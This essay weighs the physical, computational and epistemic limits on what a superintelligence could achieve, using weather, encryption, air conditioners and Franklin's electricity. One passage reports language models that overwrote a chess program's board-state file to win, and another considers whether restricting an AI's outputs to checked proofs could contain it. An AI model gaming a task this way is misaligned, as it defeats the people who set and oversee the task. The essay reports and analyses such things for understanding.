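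This reply works when the agent can keep measuring the system and has a strong enough way to push it. The weather is a harder case. A push to the atmosphere grows as an error does, so with a doubling time of two days it would be 32 times larger after ten days. But unless the push is larger than the errors in the measurements, nobody can tell where it will send a storm. A superintelligence that wanted to change a hurricane's course would need sensors and machinery on an enormous scale, and it would have to keep using them, because the weather would soon diverge from the plan if it lost contact. Other agents could also counteract its pushes.

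An agent can prepare for events it cannot predict or control. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and Palmer describes how aid agencies decide in advance how likely an event must be before they send supplies. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth paying for when the probability of the event is greater than C/L.

Better prediction would reduce the cost of preparation. Suppose protecting a town for a week costs £1 million, a flood would cost it £10 million, and the chance of a flood is 5 per cent every week. Protection costs more than it saves on average, so the town goes without and loses an average of £500,000 a week. Somebody who could foresee every flood would pay for protection only when one was coming, at an average of £50,000 a week. A superintelligence that couldn't foresee floods might still design cheaper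 defences or persuade people to build elsewhere. One LessWrong reader proposed reducing hurricane damage by changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people build houses on the coast.

The same reader pointed out that a real agent doesn't have to play the game as the designers intended, and listed ways to cheat at pinball, from magnets to replacing the machine's chips. Rock-paper-scissors also has a provable limit. If players choose without seeing each other's hands, nobody can expect to win more than a third of the rounds against an opponent who chooses at random. A robot from the Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo wins every round because it uses a camera to detect the shape the human hand is taking and responds within milliseconds.

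Another reader, siding with Heninger, argued that even the best possible Go player, if limited to legal moves, would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. This is correct, and it applies outside Go, since a large advantage in money, territory or equipment can make up for worse thinking. Someone replied that people are giving AI systems as many advantages as they can.

### Light and heat

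Physics also limits how fast a mind can think and sets a minimum on the energy it needs. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and cross a brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could send signals across itself as quickly as a brain does.

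The limit is tighter for a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than ours. To stay as closely connected as a brain, relative to its speed of thought, it would have to fit within about 45 metres. Copies of it in London and Sydney would wait more than nine minutes of their own time for a message to arrive. They could still work together, but much less closely than the parts of one brain do.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases heat of at least

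kT ln 2,

where k is again Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum would pay for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Even if each of the brain's 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second needed a hundred erasures, the same power could support thousands of times as much thinking. Computers are further from the limit than brains. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses about 700 watts to perform some 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit per operation. In principle, a computer that avoided erasing information could go below the minimum. Electricity supplies and cooling will limit AI long before Landauer's law does.

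### Problems that no efficient method is likely to solve

Some tasks are beyond any computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. As far as anybody knows, people can't do this either, so this limit gives us no advantage over a machine.

NP-hard problems matter more in practice. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, such as protein folding in simplified models. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and the number grows extremely fast as the list gets longer.

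Finding the shortest route through a set of points is hard in general but, as with protein folding, not in every case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Researchers also have a route through 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People who draw a route by eye through a few dozen points usually come within about ten per cent of the shortest. A superintelligence could therefore save a delivery company perhaps a tenth of the distance a sensible driver would cover. Existing software already achieves nearly all of that saving, so the difficulty of finding a perfect route hardly affects the result.

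For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. One example is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true and NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, no efficient method can guarantee more. OpenAI's claimed proof would establish the conjecture if it survives review. But a guarantee has to cover even the most difficult networks, and the method often does much better on ordinary ones.

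Encryption is different because its designers want nearly every case to be hard. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A conventional computer at room temperature that erased one bit for each value it tried would need around 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, a trillion times what the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, about 3 × 10³⁸, but that is still too many. So a superintelligence couldn't find the key by trying every value. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a thief can still try to steal the key or trick its owner.

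### Which limits would hold a superintelligence back

A limit reduces what a superintelligence could achieve only if the superintelligence could reach that limit and its goal requires going beyond it. Few of the limits meet both conditions.

| Limit | Room above humans | Would it constrain impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play in tic-tac-toe | None | No, because nothing important depends on it |
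| Perfect play in chess | At least 700 rating points | No, programs already beat everyone |
| Forecasting day-to-day weather | About five days, if the two-week estimate is right | Yes, for plans that need the weather on a distant date |
| Speed of light | Signals three million times faster than nerves | Only for very fast minds spread over long distances |
| Heat from erasing bits | Thousands of times a brain's efficiency, probably more | No |
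| Exact answers to NP-hard problems | Small for delivery routes, unknown for many others | Seldom, where a good approximation is enough |
| Trying every 256-bit key | None, since nobody can do it | Yes, unless there is a shortcut or someone steals the key |

These limits don't reduce the lower bound set by human achievements, because people faced the same physics and mathematics. In June 1944 the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, postponed the Normandy landings by a day because forecasters expected a storm. They then predicted a short improvement, and the troops landed on 6 June. If Lorenz was right, a superintelligence planning the invasion in early May couldn't have known which day would have better weather. Eisenhower's planners didn't know either, so they had chosen a few days with suitable tides and kept the fleet ready to wait.

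## Why an eleventh-century observer could not judge an air conditioner

The limits on tic-tac-toe, weather forecasts and code-breaking come from rules that people already know. Most of the problems a superintelligence might work on, such as curing a disease or winning a war, also depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet. Yudkowsky uses air conditioning to explain why these undiscovered facts make it hard to set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

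His example appears in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI safety, much of which he wrote. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to bring in cool river water and run it over surfaces indoors. But if someone showed them a drawing of an air conditioner, without explaining it or switching one on, they would have no reason to think it was a good plan.

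### What the drawing leaves out

An air conditioner is a closed loop of pipe, partly indoors and partly outdoors, with a fluid inside. It works because a liquid takes in heat when it boils and releases heat when it condenses, and because the liquid's boiling point depends on pressure. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 70 °C on top of Everest, where the pressure is lower.

R-134a, a fluid common in refrigerators and cars, boils at about 5 °C under 3.5 times normal air pressure and at about 50 °C under 13 times. An air conditioner keeps the pressure low indoors, so a room at 25 °C is hot enough to boil the fluid, which takes heat from the room as it boils. An electric pump then squeezes the vapour to the higher pressure. Outdoors, the vapour condenses at about 50 °C, and because that is hotter than the air even on a summer day, the heat flows into the air. A narrow valve lets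 the pressure drop again, and the liquid returns indoors.

People in the eleventh century knew that a drying cloth feels cold. But nobody measured air pressure until the 1640s or the heat of boiling until the 1760s, and electric motors came later still. A drawing of an air conditioner would have shown them a box with no water, ice or wind in it and a part that gets hot, so a sensible person might have taken it for a stove.

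A careful engineer of the time might have found a limit on cooling by trial. When the air is at 35 °C and 60 per cent humidity, evaporation cannot cool a wet surface below about 28 °C. If the river was no cooler than that and no snow was within reach, the engineer would have concluded that no house could be cooler than 28 °C. That was true of every method the engineer knew, but an air conditioner can cool a room to 20 °C.

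### Rich domains

Cooling a house was a problem in a rich domain. A domain is rich if its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregular for us to find all the best ones, and if what we know of how it works does not let us easily prove that an event is impossible or a goal unreachable.

Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Chess as a pure game meets the first but only partly meets the second. Nobody can search all the strategies, but anyone can prove that a bishop that starts on a white square can never capture a piece on a black one, however clever the player is.

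A chess game between two people in a room is much richer than chess on paper. A player can choose moves that suit the opponent's weaknesses or hum to distract them. A player can also offer a bribe, drug the opponent's tea, swap two pieces unseen, or sabotage the cameras to frame the opponent for cheating. By the same reasoning, tic-tac-toe in a room is richer than Go on paper. A human brain is richer still, followed by the internet and then the whole world.

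Machines have already gone outside the tasks they were given. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told language models to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, and some of them overwrote the file that recorded the position. An older case involved no intelligence. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular electrical oscillation. One of the winning circuits acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer instead of producing its own oscillation.

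### Strategies that people cannot foresee or recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. The usual reason is that it is smarter than we are, but Arbital notes that a less capable agent could also surprise us by searching where people find it hard to look. The circuit that became a radio is an example of such a surprise.

An agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form a winning strategy that we would not recognise as one even if we saw it in advance. The air conditioner is an example for an eleventh-century observer. Whether an agent is uncontainable, strongly or otherwise, depends on the domain. A superintelligence could surprise us in medicine but not at tic-tac-toe on paper.

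The best-known case from a machine is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The commentators knew every rule of Go and still did not understand where the move would lead.

How often people would be unable to judge a superintelligence's work depends on the field. In mathematics they usually could judge it, because a person or a computer can check a proof step by step without having thought of it. In medicine people already have trouble judging drugs that humans design, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. A superintelligence's drug might look no more promising to specialists than the ones that fail.

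A trial would show whether the strategy worked, in the eleventh century or today. Anyone who stood in front of a working air conditioner would know within minutes that it cooled the room, and an eleventh-century scholar could probably have learned why in a few weeks. Strong uncontainability means only that we cannot judge the strategy before it is tried. The air conditioner is no evidence for the separate claim that a superintelligence would have ideas no human could follow even after seeing them work and hearing an explanation.

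### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into a related problem in the 1960s. After selling a story about a chimpanzee with an artificially enhanced mind, he proposed a sequel about an enhanced human. His editor, John Campbell, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account and explains the general problem using Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they still knew that it would try to win.

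Yampolskiy (2019) turns this into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out perfect prediction, but Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out a gap in the reasoning, since a person with paper and enough time could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get its exact move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to find the move, which is longer than the time since the eleventh century. So the principle holds for anyone who has to predict the move in time to use the prediction.

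A chess computer whose moves you can't predict is still different from one that moves at random. Suppose you have no idea where Deep Blue will move, so you give each of its 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance. Arbital compares it with a program that picks one of the 20 at random. Your forecast of the next move would be the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. An odd move by the random program is probably a blunder, whereas an odd move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed.

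Deep Blue is a weak example of a predictable result. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, and it had lost to him the year before. That score corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. Today's programs lead the best humans by around 700, which makes the winner of a match easy to predict.

We can also be confident that an agent will achieve a goal only if the goal is achievable. Even a good tic-tac-toe player will not beat a careful child. Vinge's point therefore supports lower bounds, where a precedent shows that the goal is possible, but it does not show that a superintelligence would achieve anything it wanted.

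### Why the ceiling fails

A ceiling has to cover every strategy open to a superintelligence. Divide these strategies into K, those that rest on facts we know, and U, those that rest on facts we don't. If V_K and V_U are the best results in each group, then the best result overall is

V = max(V_K, V_U).

We might prove that V_K ≤ u by studying every method we can think of. This would not prove that V ≤ u, because it puts no bound on V_U. In a rich domain, we can't search all of K either. Under strong uncontainability, we also could not work out how well a strategy from U would do, even if somebody gave it to us.

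The only other way to prove a ceiling is to show that some property shared by all strategies, including unknown ones, keeps every result at or below u. The eleventh-century engineer could have tried this by arguing that heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, so a house can lose heat only to something cooler than itself. That is correct, and an air conditioner obeys it at every step. The engineer's mistake would have been to assume that people have to find something cooler, when a pump and a valve can make it.

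### Goals that turned out to be impossible

A limit may exist even if we don't know of one. People in the eleventh century could not have proved that it was impossible to cool a house with a machine, fly, turn lead into gold, or build a wheel that turns forever. Engineers have since managed the first two, but lead cannot be turned into gold by chemistry alone, and a wheel that turns forever is impossible. Someone who treated all four as achievable because nobody could rule them out would have been wrong about the last two.

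The eleventh-century Persian physician Ibn Sina, known in Europe as Avicenna, wrote that alchemists could make good imitations of gold but could not truly change one metal into another. He was right about their methods, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing nuclei, and a lead nucleus has 82 protons while a gold nucleus has 79. Yampolskiy quotes this limit as one that should hold even for an arbitrarily smart agent, provided it uses only non-radioactive chemical reagents.

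That proviso is necessary because in 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that near misses between lead nuclei in their collider had made gold by knocking three protons out of a nucleus. The process produced about 29 trillionths of a gram over four years. Ibn Sina had no way to know that a limit on chemistry was not also a limit on physics.

### How much of everyday physics is already known

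The physicist Sean Carroll gives a reason to doubt the air conditioner example's suggestion that we are as ignorant as people were a thousand years ago. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that physicists completely know the basic laws behind everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. His claim does not cover dark matter, black holes or the early universe.

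His argument relies on a feature of effective field theories, the kind of theory now used in particle physics. Physicists can use the equations of such a theory to work out the range of energies in which it should hold. They could not do this with Newton's law of gravity, so astronomers had to find its limits by observation. Physicists have tested the current theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, and everyday life stays below 10⁹, even after including the nuclear reactions inside the Sun and a safety margin.

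If an undiscovered particle interacted noticeably with ordinary matter, the theory implies that collisions in accelerators could create it. Experiments have ruled out unknown particles, up to about half the mass of the Z boson, that interact with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. Heavier particles would have to be too rare to matter. Measurements also show that any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. Carroll says that the last newly discovered particle or force to be used in technology was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947.

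*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a blog about computational complexity, objects to Carroll's claim that we understand the physics of daily life, because leading minds in almost any age would have said the same. The ancient Greeks probably thought so, and so did Newton's successors, but daily life now includes satellite navigation, which needs corrections from relativity. One reader added that a Munich professor advised the young Max Planck against physics because almost everything had already been discovered. Planck went on to start quantum theory. These examples are a good reason for caution, but Carroll can answer that earlier physicists had no theory that specified the range of conditions where it applied. He also presents his conclusion as well supported but possibly wrong.

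*General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) raises another objection, which is that accelerator experiments show how electrons behave in accelerators, and some extra effect might be zero there but not in a brain. No experiment can rule this out everywhere at once. But nobody has found such an effect, and physics would be much harder to do if its laws differed between kinds of objects. Every ceiling based on physics assumes that the laws are the same for all of them.

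A greater weakness for setting ceilings is that people can know the basic laws without knowing what they make possible. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) gives the example of a snooker table. In principle, physicists could predict the game from the behaviour of its roughly 10²³ particles, but no computer will ever be big enough, so they use classical mechanics to follow the 22 balls instead. Carroll agrees that understanding atoms helps little with psychology or economics.

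Superconductors show that a discovery can be surprising without requiring new basic laws. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that a ceramic could carry current without resistance at a higher temperature than any previously known material. Physicists had known the laws governing its electrons for decades, but nobody had used them to predict the effect, and physicists still disagree about how it works. The facts missing from the drawing of the air conditioner were also of this kind, since they concern how ordinary fluids behave in bulk. So if Carroll is right, a superintelligence won't find a new force to use against us or on our behalf, but it could still find many new uses for the forces we already know.

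### Can anyone test the claim?

The claim that a superintelligence might have a strategy we can't imagine is compatible with any observation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the economy with AI. They write that nobody can test a theory in practice if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but not about earlier systems. They are criticizing the theory that AI systems will have alien goals, but the same complaint applies to claims about unimaginable abilities.

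Yudkowsky replied to the more general charge in the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, where he described what happens when AI passes a certain level of capability as "a falsifiable hypothesis". He added that if the hypothesis isn't falsified, everyone will be dead. The hypothesis is therefore testable in principle, but people deciding whether to build the system need evidence before then.

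Narrower versions of the claim are easier to test. Researchers could mix a machine's plans with plans known to be poor, ask experts which will work, and then try them all. If experts kept picking out the good plans as the machines improved, strong uncontainability would look unlikely in that field. AlphaGo's 37th move was an informal trial of this sort, and experts misjudged it. Such tests could still mislead, because experts who judge today's systems well might misjudge the plans of later systems in the same field.

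The cautious version of the claim is that there is at least a one-in-three chance we could not foresee all the strategies of a superintelligence whose options go beyond proving theorems. The radio circuit and AlphaGo make this modest claim believable. The extreme version, that nothing can be ruled out, is easy to test and false, since physics rules out a good deal.

### Ceilings that survive

Vinge later wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", but others thought they could see some way past it. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that people can use the laws of physics to exclude at least some futures. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept physical limits. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they explain that they imagined technology close to the limits of what is physically possible.

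Conservation of energy is the firmest of these limits. No strategy, known or unknown, should let a machine give out more energy than it takes in or has stored. But this limit is very high. Fusing a thousand tonnes of hydrogen into helium would release about as much energy as the world uses in a year, and the oceans contain far more hydrogen than that.

The light-speed limit has some independent support. If faster-than-light travel were possible, visitors from distant civilisations could have reached us more easily, and we have seen none. This evidence is weak, because there may be no other civilisations.

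People could also try to limit what a superintelligence could do by restricting its outputs. If it could only output proofs, and a simple program checked them before anyone saw them, it would have few obvious ways to affect the world. But the machine would still be a physical object, and it might affect the world in ways its designers had not considered, just as the engineers who built the Sussex circuit had not thought of it as a radio. Nobody knows how reliable such a restriction would be.

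Thermodynamics even sets a limit on air conditioners that nobody has invented yet. To move heat Q out of a room at temperature T₁ into warmer air at T₂, any machine needs at least

W = Q × (T₂ − T₁) / T₁

of work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a room at 20 °C and outside air at 35 °C, this is about 5 per cent of the heat. A machine that removes 3,000 watts of heat therefore needs at least 150 watts of power. An ordinary one uses about 900, so the best possible design could be about six times as efficient.

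In 2014 Aaswath Raman, Shanhui Fan and colleagues at Stanford University put a specially coated mirror on a roof in direct sunlight. It stayed almost 5 °C cooler than the surrounding air and used no electricity. The mirror gives off infrared light at wavelengths that pass through the atmosphere, so its heat goes into space, which is far colder than any room. The formula still holds, but the minimum of 150 watts applies only to machines that release their heat into the air outside. The group measured about 40 watts of cooling per square metre, so removing 3,000 watts would take about 75 square metres of roof.

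## What Franklin could and could not foresee about electricity

Benjamin Franklin is a real counterpart to the imaginary eleventh-century observer of the air conditioner. His letters record what he expected of electricity when nobody yet knew what it could do. He was a printer in Philadelphia who spent much of the late 1740s experimenting with static electricity, before there were practical motors, telegraphs or computers. Anyone judging today what a superintelligence could do is in a rather similar position, so it is worth checking which of Franklin's expectations came true and whether he had good reason to rule anything out.

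### One fluid and a glass bottle

In 1745 or 1746 Peter Collinson, a London merchant, sent Franklin's library company a glass tube that gives off sparks when rubbed. Franklin's *Experiments and Observations on Electricity, Made at Philadelphia in America* (1751) describes an experiment with three people. A and B stand on wax, which keeps electricity from escaping into the floor. A rubs the tube and B draws a spark from it. C, standing on the floor, can then get a spark from either of them. But if A and B touch each other instead, they get a stronger spark, and afterwards neither has any charge left.

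Franklin concluded that rubbing a tube moves an electrical fluid that everyone already contains, rather than creating electricity. The fluid passes from the person rubbing the tube (A) into the tube, and from the tube to a second person (B). This leaves A with too little fluid, or minus, and B with too much, or plus, by exactly the same amount. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Franklin, Benjamin* (2008) identifies this principle as the law of conservation of charge, which physicists still treat as fundamental. Heilbron (1999), in *From horsehair to lightning rods*, suggests that Franklin found the law because he thought like a bookkeeper. More than 20 years earlier, Franklin had argued that the pleasure and pain in the world always add up to zero.

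He used the same bookkeeping to explain the Leyden jar, a glass bottle of water with a wire through its cork, which could store a painful shock. Suppose the top and the bottom of the bottle each start with 20 units of fluid. Each stroke of the tube adds one unit to the top and drives one out of the bottom, so after n strokes

top = 20 + n and bottom = 20 − n,

and the total is always 40.

To find where the charge was, Franklin and his friends took a charged bottle apart. It still gave a shock without its wire. They poured the water into another bottle and got no shock. Then they refilled the first bottle with fresh water from a teapot, and it gave a shock, so they decided the power was in the glass. A flat pane between two lead plates worked just as well.

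Franklin knew from experiment that two minus bodies repel each other, but his theory described them only as short of electrical fluid, which didn't explain the repulsion. The German physicist Franz Aepinus later explained it by supposing that ordinary matter repels itself when it lacks its fluid. In the meantime, researchers could use the theory to predict what would happen when they brought charged and uncharged objects together.

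Franklin also argued that a jar can hold only a limited charge. After 20 strokes the bottom of the bottle is empty, so he said that nobody could force any more fluid into the top. The logic is valid, but no jar gets near this limit. A typical jar might move 30 millionths of a coulomb of charge, while the electrons in one gram of its lead lining carry about 38,000 coulombs, roughly a billion times as much. In practice, charging stops when a spark breaks through the glass or jumps around it, which Franklin had also seen. A jar with better insulation can therefore hold more.

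### From a turkey dinner to the lightning rod

By the spring of 1749 Franklin had a good theory of electricity but had found no practical use for it. On 29 April he wrote to Peter Collinson that he was a little chagrined to have discovered "Nothing in this Way of Use to Mankind". As hot weather was making the experiments less pleasant, he proposed to end the season with a party on the banks of the Schuylkill. The guests would kill a turkey with an electric shock, roast it on an electrically turned spit, and drink the health of Europe's electrical experimenters from electrified glasses.

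Fifteen months later he wrote to Collinson with a use for electricity. He had found that a needle connected to the ground would quietly drain the charge from an object a foot away, whereas a blunt piece of iron had to come within about three inches and then drew a loud spark. He charged one pan of a large pair of scales and let it swing over an upright iron punch. The pan dipped towards the punch and sparked. When he fixed a needle to the punch, the pan lost its charge silently and rose again. According to Heilbron, he had also counted a dozen similarities between lightning and electric sparks, including their colour and the way they followed metal. So he suggested putting sharp iron rods on houses, churches and ships, with a wire running into the ground or the water.

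Franklin's claim that rods could protect buildings from lightning was a forecast from a model when he wrote it. His largest charged object was a pasteboard tube about ten feet long, and he was reasoning about clouds that covered perhaps 10,000 acres. He therefore proposed a test in which a man in a sentry box on a tower would try to draw sparks from a tall iron rod as clouds passed over. French experimenters near Paris succeeded in May 1752, and people soon began to protect buildings with rods. That precedent made protection from lightning a firm lower bound on what electrical knowledge could do.

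Franklin was right that rods protect buildings but mostly wrong about how. He thought a sharp point would drain a cloud before it could strike. A rod actually works by giving the lightning a safe path to the ground, and sharp rods may be worse at this than blunt ones. *Lightning Rod Improvement Studies* (Charles Moore and colleagues, 2000) reports seven summers of tests on a mountain in New Mexico, in which lightning struck twelve blunt rods and none of the sharp ones nearby.

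Franklin admitted he had doubts about his explanation but didn't think they mattered much, because people can stop their china from falling without knowing why things fall. He was right for the purpose of a lower bound, which requires only that the method works. The explanation matters when someone changes the method. For example, a thin wire would be enough if it only had to drain a cloud slowly, but a real strike can melt it.

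### Motors, telegraphs and computers

In 1750, Franklin could have pointed to two machines of his own as evidence that electricity could drive machinery. One, a spit for roasting turkey, was a wooden disk with about thirty glass arms, each tipped with a brass thimble. A charged bottle attracted each thimble, gave it a spark and pushed it away. With a second, oppositely charged bottle beside it, the wheel made 12 to 15 turns a minute, even when carrying a hundred Spanish dollars, a load of about 2.7 kilograms. The other wheel ran on its own stored charge for half an hour. He thought such wheels might ring chimes or turn lightweight models of the solar system.

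These showed that an electric motor was possible, but an engineer of the time could have made a sensible case against larger ones. A bottle stored perhaps one joule of energy. Lifting a hundred kilograms of grain by one metre takes about a thousand joules, or a thousand full bottles, and charging that many by turning a glass globe would have taken more work than lifting the grain by hand.

This reasoning is correct for every source of electricity known in 1750. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 was the first to supply a steady current. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that a current moves a compass needle, and in 1831 Michael Faraday generated a current by moving a magnet near a wire. After that, a steam engine could supply the work in place of a person's arm. Steam engines had been pumping water out of English mines since 1712, so the obstacle in 1750 was a lack of knowledge about electricity.

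The telegraph was easier to foresee. Franklin's group had lit spirits with a spark sent across the river through the water alone. In 1753 an anonymous letter in the *Scots Magazine* proposed sending messages over wires, one for each letter of the alphabet. But Franklin doubted an English report that a shock had crossed a wide stretch of dry ground. He had packed dry earth into a glass tube, found that it would not carry a shock, and suspected that the English gravel contained metal. His experiment was sound, but real ground is usually damp below the surface, and telegraph engineers later used the ground in place of a return wire.

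Franklin had no evidence for or against the possibility of a computer. It depended on switches with no moving parts, on the electron, which J. J. Thomson identified in 1897, and on a theory of computation from the 1930s. When Franklin wrote that the "beneficial uses" of electricity were not yet known but were doubtless very considerable, he meant the purposes it served in nature, not future inventions.

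### Balloons and Mesmer's fluid

Another well-known remark attributed to Franklin is his reply when someone asked what use a new invention was: "What is the use of a newborn child?" Franklin was talking about balloons, though writers sometimes attach the story to electricity, with Faraday as the speaker. The University of Houston's *Franklin and Balloons* connects the remark with the first manned flight, on 21 November 1783. American Heritage places it three months earlier, at the launch of a hydrogen balloon in Paris. Chapin (1985) asks in his title, *A Legendary Bon Mot?*, whether the remark is a legend.

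The balloon is a useful check on the comparison with electricity because it never became nearly as important. People have used balloons to watch battlefields and carry weather instruments, and airships carried passengers for a few decades.

In 1784 Franklin examined a supposed discovery that came to nothing. The physician Franz Mesmer claimed to cure illness with an invisible fluid called animal magnetism, and Louis XVI appointed Franklin and other scientists to investigate. They found that blindfolded patients had fits when they believed someone was magnetising them, and felt nothing when someone did it without their knowledge. The commissioners concluded that the fluid did not exist.

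In the early 1780s nobody could have proved that electricity, balloons or animal magnetism would not transform the world, but only electricity did. Anyone who uses Franklin's electricity as the model for a superintelligence is choosing the example with hindsight. The comparison can show that a new thing may have enormous uses that nobody can foresee at the start, but not that every strange new thing has them.

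### Experts who ruled things out

Franklin did not claim that electricity would never be useful, but other experts have said this about other discoveries. The most famous case is Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine".

He had good reasons. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only something like one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. The average return on a proton was therefore about

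17,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.17 electronvolts,

and giving each proton its speed took up to 500,000. As a source of power, the method fell short by a factor of about three million.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a different method. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split two more atoms, and the number would double at every step. Eighty doublings give about 10²⁴ atoms, the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

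Electrical engineers made a similar mistake about lighting. In 1879 William Preece, the British Post Office's electrician, dismissed the idea of dividing an electric current among many small lamps as an *ignis fatuus*, a false light that leads travellers astray. The lamps that engineers were considering had low resistance and needed large currents, which wasted power by heating the wires. Thomas Edison used a thin, high-resistance filament, so his lamp could run on a higher voltage and a smaller current. The heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. A lamp that runs at 110 volts instead of 10 needs an eleventh of the current for the same power, so the same wire loses 1/121 as much heat.

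Many others have failed to foresee what science and technology would make possible. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to determine it from starlight. In the early 1900s the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine.

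Lists of things that experts wrongly declared impossible are certainly cherry-picked. Suppose experts declare a thousand things impossible and 50 of them later happen. A writer who collects 40 of those 50 has a list on which every prediction was wrong, although 95 per cent of all the predictions were right. Nobody has a full record of such predictions, so nobody knows what share of them were wrong.

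One could just as easily list supposed limits that turned out to be real. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine claims to have squared the circle, trisected the angle, doubled the cube or built a perpetual motion machine. No one had yet proved any of these impossible. In the following century mathematicians proved that the first three can't be done with ruler and compass, and physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out the fourth.

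People can also foresee the future correctly. MIRI's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, cites two cases. Szilard saw that a chain reaction could be a weapon and filed his patent so that it stayed secret from the Nazis. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated, to within 2 °C and without modern data or theory, how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. But these examples are also hand-picked.

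Even a biased list is good evidence that an expert's confidence doesn't prove a limit, since one failure is enough, but it can't show that claimed limits usually fail. How the experts reasoned is more informative than how many were wrong. Rutherford, Preece and Newcomb studied the methods they knew, were roughly right about those, and extended the conclusion to methods they didn't know. The mathematicians instead found a property that every ruler-and-compass construction must have, and the physicists found a law that every machine must obey. When someone claims that a superintelligence could never do something, we can ask which kind of reasoning supports the claim.

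### A technology that does the inventing

People had to find the uses of electricity. Nearly two hundred years passed between Franklin's turkey dinner and the first electronic computers, during which thousands of people had to notice things, build instruments, raise money and fail. Like electricity, a superintelligence would be a new phenomenon, but it would also be an inventor that could look for its own applications.

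Missing equipment explains only some of the delay. Ørsted's discovery required a battery, a wire and a compass. Many laboratories already had wire and a compass when Volta published his battery in 1800, but it took 20 years for someone to put the compass beside the wire and see what happened. Faraday's discovery took another 11, and he used only wire, iron, magnets and a battery. A faster mind that tried everything it could do with a battery might have saved most of those 31 years. The fifty years before Volta would have been harder to shorten, because his battery grew out of a dispute about why frogs' legs twitched when they touched two metals, which could not begin until someone had seen them twitch.

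Yudkowsky told Horgan that it is "just plain weird" to extend a graph of technological progress past the point where it predicts AI smarter than humans, since such an AI "breaks your graphs". The history of electricity gives some support to this objection, because human researchers set its pace and a faster inventor could move more quickly. The objection is a fair one to treating the time electricity took as a minimum. But it doesn't give us a new timetable, since some steps, such as growing cells in a laboratory, take the same time no matter who is thinking about them.

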